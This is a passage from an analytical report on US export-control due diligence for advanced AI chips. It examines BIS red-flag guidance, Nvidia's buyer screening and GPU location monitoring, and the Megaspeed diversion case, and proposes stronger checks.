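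One of the warning signs added in 2025 is already out of date. It concerned cloud companies that help foreign customers train certain advanced models, and it relied on a control on model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). BIS abolished that control in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster.

### The May 2025 guidance

BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) is much more specific to AI chips. Its 11 red flags fall into roughly six groups:

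- Buyer history: the customer received no advanced chips before October 2022, or received some and has bought far more since.
- Ownership: the seller can't establish where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, or the customer won't say.
- Address: the customer gives only a home address for a large order, operates from a virtual or legal office, shares an address with a restricted party, or is in a country that needs a licence. A missing website is also a red flag, as are suspicious differences between its English and foreign-language versions.
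- Delivery: the installation address is unknown, or the goods are going to a bank, mail centre, freight company or other business with no obvious need for them.
- Data-centre capacity: the site can't confirm that it has the power, cooling and space to run the hardware.
- Cloud customers: a cloud company can't confirm that its users have their headquarters outside China.

Taken literally, the two red flags about buyer history cover most of the AI industry. A start-up founded in 2024 meets the first, and an established cloud company that has expanded since 2022 meets the second. Because sellers must ask questions when they see a red flag, BIS has arguably told them to look into almost every large buyer, which is close to what supporters of a duty to know want. A seller could reply that BIS defines red flags as "abnormal circumstances", and that joining the AI boom is not abnormal. That seems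 fair if buyer history is the only concern.

BIS also recommends seven actions for new customers and cloud companies, especially those outside a group of countries that are mostly US allies. The seller should check when the buyer was incorporated, who owns it and whether the order fits its business. It should tell the buyer which destinations need a licence and obtain an end-user certificate (a signed statement of who will use the goods, where and for what). It should also get a written statement from the data centre that the end user may operate there and that the site can run the servers. BIS calls on-site visits, or checks by independent auditors, a "best practice". Finally, the seller should find out whether the site can run more than 10 megawatts of AI servers.

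The guidance ends with questions that companies can add to their own forms. These cover whether the customer will use the hardware, keep it in stock, resell it or rent it out, and who the next customer is if it will be resold. BIS also suggests asking for a copy of a new customer's business licence. It suggests asking for a signed promise to pass the export rules on to later buyers as well, and a refusal to sign may be a red flag.

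### The 10-megawatt test

An eight-GPU H100 server draws at most about 10.2 kilowatts, so 10 megawatts is enough for about 980 of these servers, or some 7,800 GPUs, not counting cooling. BIS doesn't make clear whether the 10 megawatts includes cooling. If it does, and cooling and other equipment take a quarter of the power, the site can run about 735 servers.

BIS singles out these sites because they could rent a lot of computing power to companies from China and other countries of concern, so the test has little to do with smuggling. It also now looks too lenient for its purpose. Under the November 2026 rule, a seller may need a licence if a data centre provides Chinese companies with the equivalent of about 95 H100 servers, which draw just under 1 megawatt. Morrison Foerster notes that linked data centres count together, so even a small building can be part of a site over the threshold.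 A seller that asks about tenants only at 10-megawatt sites will miss many data centres where a sale may need a licence.

Comparing the order with the power available at the site is more useful for catching smugglers. If a buyer orders more servers than its data centre can run, some of the servers are probably going elsewhere.

### Screening a buyer in Manila

Suppose Harbourline Compute, an invented cloud company in Manila, orders 200 eight-GPU H100 servers from a US server maker. A sale to the Philippines ordinarily needs no licence. The server maker checks the order against the warning signs in the May 2025 guidance.

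| Check | What the seller finds | What the seller should do |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer history | Harbourline opened in 2024 and has never bought AI chips | Ask about its funding and customers, and continue if the answers are credible |
| Ownership | Its parent is in the British Virgin Islands, and it won't name the parent's owner | Stop until it does |
| Address | Its registered office is a virtual office | Ask where its staff work |
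| Website | The English version offers cloud services to local banks, while the Chinese version offers servers for sale | Ask for an explanation, and stop if there isn't a good one |
| Delivery | The paperwork names a freight company as the final recipient | Correct the paperwork and deliver to the data centre |
| Data-centre capacity | The site has 1.2 megawatts available | Stop until Harbourline explains where the remaining servers will run |
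| Cloud customers | Harbourline signs a statement that no user has its headquarters in China | Ask who the largest tenants are |

Whether a seller can proceed depends on whether it can explain each red flag. BIS sets no number of red flags at which a seller must stop. For example, a new company with a virtual office may just be a start-up, and freight companies are often entered in the wrong field on a form.

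Harbourline's refusal to name an owner is much more serious, because ownership determines whether the sale needs a licence. Unless Harbourline names an owner, the server maker should drop the sale or submit the facts to BIS.

The power shortage is an equally serious warning sign. The order needs about 2 megawatts before cooling, and the site's 1.2 megawatts can run at most 117 of the 200 servers. Perhaps Harbourline has a second site or is waiting for a new power connection. If so, the server maker can ask the second site's operator or the power company to confirm it, and meanwhile ship only as many servers as the first site can run. Without such an explanation, at least 83 of the servers have no known site in Manila that could run them.

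The statement about tenants raises no red flag, but the server maker shouldn't rely on it much. The 200 servers provide about 25 million units of processing performance, so Harbourline could cross the 12 million threshold by renting a little under half of them to Chinese companies.

### Later rules on ownership

BIS has changed or clarified the ownership rules several times since 2025. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, confirmed that the 2023 ownership rule still applied. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), companies had doubted this because the AI Diffusion Rule had moved the requirement to another part of the regulations, and BIS had then stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule.

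BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) added in June that the guidance covers servers containing the chips. According to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026), the guidance did not, "until further notice", require data centres to stop using or servicing chips they had already received without a required licence.

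BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), the half-ownership rule that Feith described to senators, covers foreign companies at least half owned by organisations on the Entity List or certain other lists. Many sellers search the Consolidated Screening List, which combines several government lists of restricted parties, but Paul, Weiss' *New Commerce Rule Applies Entity List and Other Restrictions* warned that it omits subsidiaries restricted only because of who owns them. Sellers would have to research ownership themselves, which would make screening much harder.

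The rule's one-year suspension was due to end in November 2026, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended it to 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) linked the extension to the trade truce between the two countries. During the suspension, the restrictions generally apply only to the listed organisation itself, but BIS still expects sellers to look for red flags when they deal with that organisation's subsidiaries, according to Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule One Year Effective November 10*.

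The suspension matters less for AI chips than for most other goods. A listed Chinese company's subsidiary in Manila, for example, already needs a licence for advanced chips because its parent is in China. The suspension still leaves gaps where a listed owner is in a country without an arms embargo, or where a Chinese company owns half of a joint venture but does not count as its ultimate parent.

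### Customer checks for H200 sales to China

The January 2026 terms for selling H200-class chips to China include some of the most detailed customer checks in the EAR. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires the exporter to describe to BIS how the buyer screens its own customers and physically protects the chips. If the buyer plans to rent out the chips, the exporter must also list any remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. The exporter must also verify that the buyer will not transfer the weights of models trained on the chips to anyone not named in the application, unless BIS agrees.

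An exporter that wants this more favourable review for a sale to Shanghai must therefore name the buyer's remote users, while the server maker in the Manila example could ship without naming them. This difference is reasonable up to a point, since a known Chinese buyer is a more obvious risk. But smugglers have little reason to apply for a licence, so these checks do not expose a front company in Manila.

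The checks also rely heavily on what the buyer writes. BIS does not require the exporter to visit the site, though BIS says it will itself "routinely confirm" the relevant parts of the application. It expected about 100 more applications a year and estimated that each would take 29.7 minutes, which can hardly include a serious investigation of the buyer.

### What is law and what is advice

The licence requirements and the ban on proceeding with a transaction with knowledge of a violation are binding. The H200 checks are mandatory for any exporter that wants a case-by-case review, and BIS also describes the "robust due diligence" in its November 2026 rule as a requirement.

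Most of the red flags and recommended actions are only advice. In the May 2025 document, BIS "encourages" companies to consider its suggested questions. A server maker that does not visit a data centre or compare the order with the site's power capacity hasn't necessarily broken any rule. But ignoring a red flag is risky, because BIS can cite that as evidence of knowledge.

BIS can make a checklist compulsory. In January 2025 it issued a rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), to help foundries and chip-packaging companies comply with the controls. The rule introduced a form, *Supplement No. 2 to Part 743*, with 21 yes-or-no questions about certain chip designers that order from foundries. Whoever completes the form has to explain how they resolved each "yes".

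Some of the questions would also be useful to server sellers, such as whether the phone number's country code matches the address, whether the buyer is paying above the market price, and whether a company in an unrelated country is sending the money. BIS left payment out of its May 2025 red flags. That seems a mistake, because grey-market prices in China let smugglers outbid honest customers.

### What smugglers can fake

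Smugglers can read the guidance too, and most of what BIS tells sellers to look for on paper is cheap to produce, including a consistent website, a company email address, a small office and a signed end-user certificate. A nominee, who holds shares on another person's behalf, can hide the real owner even from a seller that searches the company register. A smuggler can also avoid the warning sign of a recent incorporation date by buying an old dormant company.

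A trading history is harder to fake, particularly if the seller calls former suppliers and customers instead of reading about them. Electrical capacity is even harder to fake, because building a data centre is expensive and the operator is often a separate company that the smuggler has to deceive or bribe. But a smuggler can rent space for a few months, as the front company in Malaysia did for its order of 2,400 chips, so enough power at the site shows only that the servers could run there.

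Electricity use after delivery would be a better test. Harbourline's 200 servers would draw up to 2 megawatts when busy, whereas empty cases would draw nothing. A few months after installation, the server maker could ask the data-centre operator for meter readings. Low readings might only mean that Harbourline has few tenants, but they would justify a visit. BIS doesn't recommend checking electricity use in its May 2025 guidance, where nearly all the actions are for sellers to take before shipping.

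### What small distributors can afford

Even a small distributor can make several of these checks. It can search the Consolidated Screening List for free, look up companies in registers that usually charge little, and compare an order with a site's power supply in a few minutes. It can also call the data centre on a number it has found independently. These checks would have been enough to stop the Harbourline order.

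Site visits, outside auditors and specialist ownership research cost much more. Suppose a distributor sells two servers for $500,000 each and keeps 5 percent, or $50,000. A $10,000 site visit would take a fifth of that, but only 0.2 percent of what the distributor would keep on an order for 200 servers at the same margin. A distributor therefore has little excuse for skipping a visit on a large order, but can reasonably rely on cheaper checks for a small one.

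Smugglers can split a large order among many distributors. Comparing each order with the data centre's power supply is then unlikely to expose them, because almost any data centre has enough power for two servers. BIS could reduce the problem by recommending that distributors report the buyer and installation address to the server maker, which could then compare the total number of servers ordered for a site with the number it can run.

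## How Nvidia checks its customers

Most of the checks that BIS recommends are optional, so Nvidia largely decides how closely to look at a buyer. Huang told senators the company has a global team that evaluates potential sales, conducts due diligence and identifies red flags. His written statement did not include the team's size or the number of buyers it turns away. Most of what outsiders know about the team's work comes from Teter's sworn interview, Nvidia's own announcements and press reports based on unnamed sources.

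### Reviewing a new buyer

Nvidia vets companies that buy from it directly. It apparently also vets some that buy its chips inside a server from Supermicro or Dell, since it often knows who those buyers are. Nvidia may never review a company two sales down the chain, in which case the screening depends on what the server maker or distributor asked.

The best description of Nvidia's checks comes from a July 2026 Financial Times report on the company's customers in Asia. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia* relays that Nvidia sent staff to customers' data centres, verified contracts and interviewed end users. A shell company would struggle to pass all three checks. It can rent space for a visit, but it also needs a believable contract with a real user and someone at that user who will confirm the story.

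Nvidia does not appear to have published the questions it asks buyers or the answers that lead it to refuse one. According to AsiaOne, Teter testified that neither Megaspeed's lack of revenue nor its ownership structure raised concerns in an earlier Nvidia review of the company.

Until late 2026, Teter seems to have had the final say. ABC News' *Nvidia general counsel faces questions from lawmakers about export controls* (2026) reports that, according to lawmakers, Huang had pointed to him as the person with whom "the buck stopped". Teter also oversaw Nvidia's lobbying, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia's Top Lawyer Faces US Congress as CEO Deflects Scrutiny* (2026). The executive responsible for refusing doubtful buyers was therefore also responsible for persuading Washington to let Nvidia sell more. That combination is awkward, but it isn't evidence that he let a bad buyer through.

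Nvidia can put a customer it distrusts on its no-sell list, but it has not published its criteria for doing so. The best-known case is Megaspeed, which Nvidia came to suspect of hiding some hardware from its inspectors. The list only blocks sales to the companies on it, so a smuggler whose company is listed can cheaply set up another with a clean record.

### Checking after delivery

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would "continue conducting post-shipment verifications at customer sites". It did not say how many sites it visits, how it chooses them or whether it warns the customer first. If it visited one site in a hundred and gave a week's notice, it would catch very few of the customers who divert chips.

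When House investigators asked whether Nvidia knew the location of every export-controlled GPU it had sold, Teter answered, "Every one? No." No manufacturer could honestly have said yes, so the answer is not very damaging by itself, although *Nvidia's Top Lawyer Just Handed Congress a Roadmap* (Bardella, 2026) treats it as a damaging admission. It would be more useful to know what share of those GPUs Nvidia can locate.

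Teter's answer about China is more worrying. According to Evans, he knew of no checks by Nvidia there on where the H200s it had shipped under licence ended up. Nvidia says it shipped few of them. But Chinese buyers had asked Nvidia to use two intermediaries that Mast suspects of being smuggling fronts, so it had good reason to find out who received the chips.

### From spot checks to an approved-buyer list

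In late 2024 The Information reported that the Commerce Department had asked Nvidia how its chips were reaching China, and that Nvidia had asked Dell and Supermicro to spot-check customers in Southeast Asia. Smugglers told the news site that they had evaded these checks. They may have been boasting, but one way to evade a check would be to swap serial numbers and use dummy servers, as prosecutors later alleged in the Supermicro case.

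The spot checks also had a more basic weakness, because Nvidia was relying on the companies that had made the sales, and those companies stood to lose a customer if they found something wrong.

In 2026 Nvidia put more effort into checking buyers before a sale. On 1 July, *Supermicro smuggling probes reportedly push Nvidia to tighten AI server checks further* (Chen, 2026) linked the change to the investigations of people at Supermicro. Two weeks later the Financial Times, citing three people familiar with the matter, reported that Nvidia had drawn up a list of approved buyers in Asia that left off more than half of its previous customers there. *Nvidia cuts list of approved Asian chip buyers by more than half* (Wang, 2026) describes it as an internal list meant to stop chips from reaching China through other countries. According to *Nvidia builds a white list* (Constantin, 2026), Nvidia concentrated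 on Singapore, Malaysia and Japan, and excluded companies can reapply if they make changes.

An approved-buyer list is much stronger than a no-sell list, which lets a new shell company order until someone adds it. With an approved-buyer list, a smuggler has to get each new front through another site visit and another set of interviews before it can order. This works only if server makers and distributors also refuse companies that Nvidia has not approved. Smugglers can still avoid it by setting up in a region where Nvidia doesn't keep such a list.

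Nvidia had previously authorised all of these customers, so excluding more than half of them suggests that its earlier review was lenient. Exclusion doesn't prove that a company was smuggling chips, since some honest firms may have had poor paperwork or been too small to bother with the new requirements. Excluding a company also doesn't recover the chips it has already received.

On 2 October, Dent (2026) reported in *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* that US officials had highlighted gaps in Nvidia's due diligence. If they meant its checks after July, the new approved-buyer list had not satisfied them.

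### What Fleet Intelligence measures

Fleet Intelligence is Nvidia's software for monitoring GPUs after delivery. A small program that the customer installs on its servers collects data from the GPUs and streams it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. Nvidia has made the program's code public so that customers can check what it does. Nvidia first presented the software mainly as a maintenance tool that lets operators track power use, workloads, faults and overheating.

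The service uses the GPUs' "confidential computing" features, according to PC Guide. These identify a chip by a secret key inside it, which can sign messages in a way that is very hard to forge. Smugglers can't move this key to a dummy server the way they can move a serial-number sticker with a hair dryer. The service then estimates the chip's location from the time messages take to travel between the GPU and Nvidia's servers. PC Guide compares the accuracy to guessing a computer's location from its internet address, and Wccftech says the result is the country where the chip is running.

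That should usually be enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not the customer's data centre from a warehouse near the port. The strength of the evidence also depends on whether the GPU itself signs each timed reply. If it does, a chip in Shenzhen can't appear to be in Kuala Lumpur, because its replies will arrive too late. If other software on the server can send the reply, a computer in Kuala Lumpur could reply in the chip's place.

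Fleet Intelligence can't locate a GPU that is switched off or no longer running the software. A missing signal might mean smuggling, a power cut or a technician who reinstalled the operating system. Suppose a cloud company in Kuala Lumpur has 1,000 GPUs and 80 of them, or ten servers' worth, stop reporting on the same night. That wouldn't prove smuggling, but Nvidia could ask for an explanation the next morning and hold back the next delivery until it gets one. Nvidia did not say in its November announcement what it will do when GPUs stop reporting, and if it does nothing, smugglers can evade the check by unplugging them.

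The software measures power use directly, so it could also replace the electricity-meter check that would have helped with the invented buyer in Manila. But a busy GPU's readings are much the same whether the tenant is a Malaysian bank or a Chinese AI company, so Nvidia can't use them alone to tell whether a data centre has crossed the threshold in the November 2026 rule on remote access.

It is also unclear how well the software works on older chips. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) reports that Nvidia made it available for free in May for Hopper and newer chips, but Teter testified that it does not suit Hopper. They could both be right if the software can monitor faults and power use on Hopper chips but cannot reliably verify their location. If so, the location check would be unreliable for the H100 and H200, which are among the chips smugglers have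 wanted most.

### Which customers can refuse the software

At first, any customer could decline to install Fleet Intelligence. Honest companies had some reason to install it, since it is free and helps them find faults, but smugglers had none. The roughly 100,000 GPUs that Nvidia counted in November 2026 are therefore probably among the least likely to be smuggled.

Nvidia now plans to make the software compulsory for non-US neoclouds. It has also made joining a monitoring programme a condition of official partner status for cloud companies in Southeast Asia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. The software requirement matters more, because smugglers need chips but don't need partner status.

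The November announcement did not extend the requirement to American neoclouds or to ordinary companies that run their own servers. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, notes that Nvidia's new measures affect resellers with business in Malaysia and Singapore, including an Illinois company with a hub in Malaysia. Whether such a company must install the software presumably depends on what Nvidia means by "non-US". If a US headquarters is enough for an exemption, a front company with a US address could avoid both the software and the BIS licence requirement. Nvidia could close this gap by basing the rule on where the servers are.

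### The new posts and the board committee

On 17 November 2026 Nvidia announced a National Security and Export Control Oversight Committee of three directors, chaired by Suzanne Nora Johnson. It will meet at least quarterly, partly without management present, and will hire outside experts. The trade compliance team now reports directly to the committee as well as to the chief executive, so the directors can hear about a doubtful customer without relying on the executives who want the sale.

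Two weeks later Nvidia announced that a new chief compliance officer would oversee export controls and other compliance, reporting to both the chief executive and the board. It was still considering outside candidates, and had not announced anyone for the role when Huang cited it in his Senate testimony. The company also has a new vice president of global intelligence, whose team includes former government staff and will deal with the intelligence agencies. Huang had complained that the government did not warn him about a Megaspeed executive. The new team could help Nvidia get such warnings, if the agencies are willing to share what they know.

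The compliance officer's direct line to the board matters most when a customer has ties to the chief executive. Hendrix notes that Huang had an undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. A compliance officer who reported only to Huang would have found it difficult to review that company. The new structure doesn't remove this difficulty, but it lets the officer take concerns to the board as well.

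### Which changes followed outside pressure

| When | What Nvidia changed | What had already happened |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | Asked Dell and Supermicro to spot-check customers | Commerce had reportedly asked how chips were reaching China |
| 2025 | Introduced optional monitoring software, later with location checks | Lawmakers proposed compulsory location checks in May |
| July 2026 (reported) | Cut its approved buyers in Asia by more than half | Prosecutors had charged three people linked to Supermicro, and senators had demanded tighter checks |
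| 17 November 2026 | Created the board committee | BIS had announced its new licence rule the day before, and Nvidia faced questions about Huang and Megaspeed |
| 30 November 2026 | Announced compulsory monitoring for non-US neoclouds and the new compliance post | House investigators were due to interview Huang the next day |

Most of these changes came after outside pressure. *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs* (Dille, 2026) notes that the late November measures came in the week of Huang's testimony. The timing doesn't prove that the pressure caused the changes, but in some cases there is other evidence. The Financial Times's sources attributed the approved-buyer list to pressure from Washington, and *Nvidia clamps down on export rules* (Prickett, 2026) reports that the board committee followed questions about Huang and export compliance.

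The software is a less clear case because Nvidia had developed and privately demonstrated the location technology before offering it to customers, so it may have started work before the bill appeared. Nvidia also stopped supplying Megaspeed in October 2025 without waiting for Commerce to restrict that company. It presumably had a compliance team and visited some customers before these events.

Even so, the pattern is a reason not to leave checks entirely to Nvidia's discretion. Nvidia could legally have interviewed end users or required approval for each buyer in 2023. Pressure can also fade, and Nvidia can relax its own rules more easily than Congress can repeal a law.

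### What would show that the checks work

Nvidia halved its number of approved buyers, but that doesn't show that less hardware reached China. Suppose it had 100 customers in Asia, ten of them were diverting chips, and it dropped 55. If it had chosen the 55 at random, it would have removed five or six of the smugglers. The new checks are useful only if they do much better than that. Outsiders can't judge whether they do without knowing what happened to the excluded companies.

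Nvidia could publish some of the missing figures without naming customers. The most useful would be the share of controlled GPUs that inspectors found in place during random, unannounced visits, the number they could not find, and how many of those the customer later accounted for. Nvidia could also report how long it took to stop supplying a customer after a serious warning sign, and how often it told BIS and the server makers about such signs. These figures would be more convincing if an outside auditor checked them, since Nvidia has an interest in finding few missing chips.

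The high price of Nvidia servers in China is some independent evidence that smuggling has become harder. But Nvidia tightened its checks while American, Singaporean and Taiwanese authorities were also pursuing smugglers, so the price can't show how much Nvidia's checks contributed.

A covert test would measure the screening more directly. The new board committee could hire investigators to set up 20 shell companies, each with a website, a rented rack and a plausible order, and see how many Nvidia approves. If Nvidia approved 15, the new checks would be little better than the old ones. The test would cost far less than one of Nvidia's flagship systems, and the committee could repeat it every year. The committee could also place some of the orders through server makers, to find out whether buyers that Nvidia would refuse can get the same chips from its partners.

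## What Nvidia's checks found and missed at Megaspeed

Nvidia's review of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, is the best-documented example of how Nvidia screened a buyer before its recent reforms. Nvidia found nothing wrong when Megaspeed asked to become a customer in 2023. Two years later Megaspeed was Nvidia's largest buyer in Southeast Asia, and the United States and Singapore were both investigating it. Nobody has proved that Megaspeed diverted any chips. Nvidia's review can still be judged, because a seller can screen a buyer badly even if the buyer turns out to be honest.

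### The company that approached Nvidia

Megaspeed began in 2015 as 7Road International, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* reports that a Chinese gaming business with ties to the state spun it off in Singapore under a new name. Ganguly (2026), in *The ‘Red Flags’ Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed*, used corporate records to trace a network of companies linking Megaspeed to past Chinese state investment. That investment doesn't show that the Chinese government controlled Megaspeed in 2023.

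Some US officials suspect Alice Huang, who used to run Megaspeed, of links to Chinese intelligence, an allegation China denies. C4ADS found that she became the controlling shareholder in March 2023, and Megaspeed says she left in August 2025, according to The Business Times' *Suspected Chinese spy Alice Huang left Megaspeed in August 2025, firm says* (2026).

In Teter's sworn interview, a committee aide said the company Nvidia reviewed in 2023 had no reported revenue and that its ownership had passed to an apparent shell company only days before the review. The aide asked whether Nvidia's diligence had found any significant issues. Teter answered that it "did not find any red flags", The Straits Times reported.

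That answer could mean several things. Nvidia's reviewers may never have learned about the transfer and the missing revenue, in which case they asked too few questions. They may have known about both and thought neither worth pursuing. Or they may have asked Megaspeed about them, received a convincing explanation and stopped counting them as red flags. The last would be reasonable, and Nvidia could publish the explanation to show that this is what happened.

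### What BIS expected of sellers in 2023

In its 2023 review, Nvidia could have checked Megaspeed against BIS's general list of red flags, which dates from 1996. BIS didn't issue its AI chip guidance until May 2025, so judging the review by that guidance would be unfair.

| Fact about Megaspeed in 2023 | Guidance in force at the time | What BIS added later |
|---|---|---|
| No reported revenue | Arguably a red flag, because the list includes customers with little or no business background | A buyer that received no advanced chips before October 2022 became a red flag in May 2025 |
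| Origin in a gaming business | A red flag if the order did not fit the buyer's business | A recommendation to check that the order fits the business |
| Transfer to an apparent shell company days earlier | Not specifically listed, but BIS called the list incomplete | Uncertainty about the ultimate owner became a red flag in December 2024 |

Together, these facts gave a reviewer good reason to ask who was behind the company's new owner, where the money was coming from and who the first customers would be. Each fact also has an innocent explanation. Nvidia could fairly reply that the company was eight years old and that many AI cloud companies started out in another business. A company that has just changed hands to build data centres may have no revenue yet.

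How much the ownership transfer matters depends on when in 2023 the review took place. Before BIS introduced its ownership rule that October, a hidden owner was mainly a sign that the chips might be diverted. Afterwards, a reviewer had to know who was behind the shell company to tell whether the sale needed a licence.

So Nvidia seems to have had reason under the guidance of the time to ask more questions, whether or not it did. That is far from showing that Nvidia broke the law. A customer with no revenue and an unclear owner is suspicious, but those facts alone don't make diversion highly probable, as "knowledge" in the EAR requires.

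Some of the most striking details about Megaspeed came out too late for the 2023 reviewers to be faulted for missing them. Liang (2026), in *Swiftdata, owner of Nvidia-linked Megaspeed, lists address occupied by interior design firm*, found an interior design firm at the registered address of Megaspeed's parent company, Swiftdata. But Swiftdata only moved its registration there in April 2026. Nvidia also could not have been expected to know in 2023 what US officials would later suspect about Alice Huang.

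### What Megaspeed bought

*Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Megaspeed has acquired $4.6 billion to $4.8 billion worth of Nvidia hardware since 2023, including more than 136,000 GPUs. A company with no reported revenue had become a multibillion-dollar buyer in about two years. That growth is a much stronger warning sign than anything in the 2023 review, and it gave Nvidia good reason to review Megaspeed again as the orders grew.

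Huang told House investigators that he had thought Megaspeed had "good operations", according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. He could not say whether it had any subsidiaries.

US officials noticed that Megaspeed had imported more hardware than its disclosed data centres could hold, Tom's Hardware reported in its summary of a Bloomberg investigation. If all 136,000 GPUs were in eight-GPU H100 servers, they would draw up to about 170 megawatts, not counting cooling. Blackwell systems draw more per GPU.

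A gap like this can mean that the missing servers went to China, were in a warehouse waiting for a data centre, or were in buildings that Megaspeed rented and did not advertise. Malaysia's trade ministry says that Megaspeed's affiliate there, Speedmatrix, imports servers for use in rented data centres (Tan, 2026, *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*). Nvidia could have distinguished between these explanations by asking for a list of sites and visiting them.

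Internal records that Reuters obtained contain 110 entries from 2024 and 2025 worth about $13.3 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026). That total includes deposits, loans and overlapping transactions, so it does not measure what Megaspeed bought. The two largest data-centre deals, for 96 and 100 megawatts, date from May and August 2025. The second was only a proposal, for a site due in 2026, so servers that arrived in 2024 must have gone elsewhere.

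Many of the servers in the records came from Aivres Systems, a California company with ownership links to Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the Entity List. Speedmatrix's largest orders from Aivres total about $2.5 billion. They include about 6,500 servers with H100 or H200 chips and 249 systems with GB300 chips, which belong to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. If Aivres filled these orders, more than half of Megaspeed's Nvidia hardware may have come through Aivres. Aivres therefore had at least as good an opportunity as Nvidia to ask where the hardware was going.

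The most prominent customer in the records is Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company owned by Alibaba. Speedmatrix ordered 2,248 H200 servers, and an Apex agreement covers the same number of "computing modules", so Megaspeed may have bought them all for a single Chinese tenant. Two other entries describe refundable deposits from Apex of $2.12 billion for 615 Blackwell systems and $1.52 billion for 440. Both come to about $3.45 million per system, close to what Speedmatrix agreed to pay for its GB300 systems.

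A tenant whose deposits roughly equal the price of the machines looks a lot like a buyer. The difference matters because selling the systems to Apex would have needed a licence, whereas renting them to Apex was generally lawful at the time. But large tenants sometimes pay in advance because a cloud company can't otherwise afford the hardware, so the deposits alone don't show who controlled the machines.

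In a much smaller entry, Megaspeed's Singapore company agreed to pay $42 million for 166 units with the H800, the slower chip that Nvidia designed for China. That is about $253,000 each, slightly more than Speedmatrix paid for servers with the faster H100. The H800 units may have been leftover stock that nobody could sell to China after October 2023, but the seller should still have asked why a customer in Singapore wanted them at that price.

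Nvidia's response to these records, quoted in *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its ‘policy is to comply’* (Stanciuc, 2026), does not make clear how much of this Nvidia knew. It may have known little about orders that went through Aivres, although it often knows who its server makers' customers are.

### The refused inspection and the sales block

The US government became suspicious of Megaspeed before Nvidia stopped supplying it. In a joint statement in November, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said that Commerce had opened its investigation in 2024, after its own monitoring found suspicious activity. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Counsel Details 2024 U.S. Records Request on Megaspeed* (2026) reports Teter's testimony that US authorities first asked Nvidia for records related to Megaspeed in late 2024. BIS asked for a much broader set of records in May 2025.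 In June, its agents inspected Megaspeed with Singaporean law enforcement and interviewed Alice Huang.

Nvidia also tried to inspect Megaspeed's sites in Malaysia, but Megaspeed refused. Teter then had Megaspeed and Speedmatrix put on the no-sell list. This was the right response to a refused inspection, even though Nvidia lost a very large account. But Nvidia acted only after investigators had asked it about Megaspeed at least twice, so the case doesn't show that its own checks would have caught the problem.

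The date of the block is disputed. Teter testified that he ordered it in October 2025. The joint statement from Commerce and Justice dates the no-sell listing to June 2025, and Huang told senators that Nvidia stopped supplying Megaspeed that month, according to The News International's *Nvidia cut off Megaspeed after resistance to AI chip inspections, Huang says* (2026). Perhaps Nvidia stopped its own deliveries in June and made the block formal in October, though that would not explain why the departments date the listing itself to June.

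The four-month discrepancy matters because Speedmatrix's $804 million order for GB300 systems dates from July 2025. If Nvidia blocked Megaspeed in October, it still accepted the company as a customer when the order was placed. If the block came in June, Megaspeed placed one of its largest orders with a server maker a month after Nvidia had refused to supply it. Reuters could not establish whether Aivres delivered the systems.

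Either way, Megaspeed ordered so much through Aivres that a block on direct sales would have had little effect unless Nvidia also told its server makers about it. Teter indicated that Nvidia may not have told them.

Teter also testified that Nvidia did not tell the US government that Megaspeed had turned its inspectors away. Nvidia probably had no legal duty to do so, but its silence is hard to defend, because BIS had asked it for records about Megaspeed and would have wanted to know.

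Teter was asked whether he knew of Megaspeed diverting chips to China and said, "I don't think I know that even today." He added that no one had raised a concern about diversion. The second statement is hard to reconcile with the records requests. BIS may not have told Nvidia what it suspected, but a company's top lawyer could reasonably be expected to guess why export control investigators wanted its sales records.

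### When Huang learned of the block

Huang and Teter gave contradictory accounts of when Huang learned of the block. On 1 December 2026, Huang told the two House committees, "I didn't know until later, quite a bit later, in fact." Teter testified the next day that he had told Huang "right away". "I told him that we should do it, and he accepted it," Teter said, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia general counsel says he told Jensen Huang 'right away' about Megaspeed* (2026). On 3 December, Huang repeated to the Senate Banking Committee that he had not known immediately.

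Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, accused Huang of lying. Nvidia had no immediate comment. One of the two men may have misremembered a conversation from a year earlier. A written record from the time, if one exists, could show which.

The contradiction probably matters little for Nvidia's legal liability, because what Teter knew can count as the company's knowledge whether or not he told Huang. It matters more for judging how well the company managed Huang's conflict of interest. If Teter's account is right, he asked Huang to approve a decision that Huang should have had no part in, though Teter may not have known about the conflict and Huang did not block the decision. If Huang's account is right, Nvidia cut off its largest customer in Southeast Asia without its chief executive hearing about it. That seems less likely, but it would have kept him out of the decision.

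### Nvidia's approach to BIS

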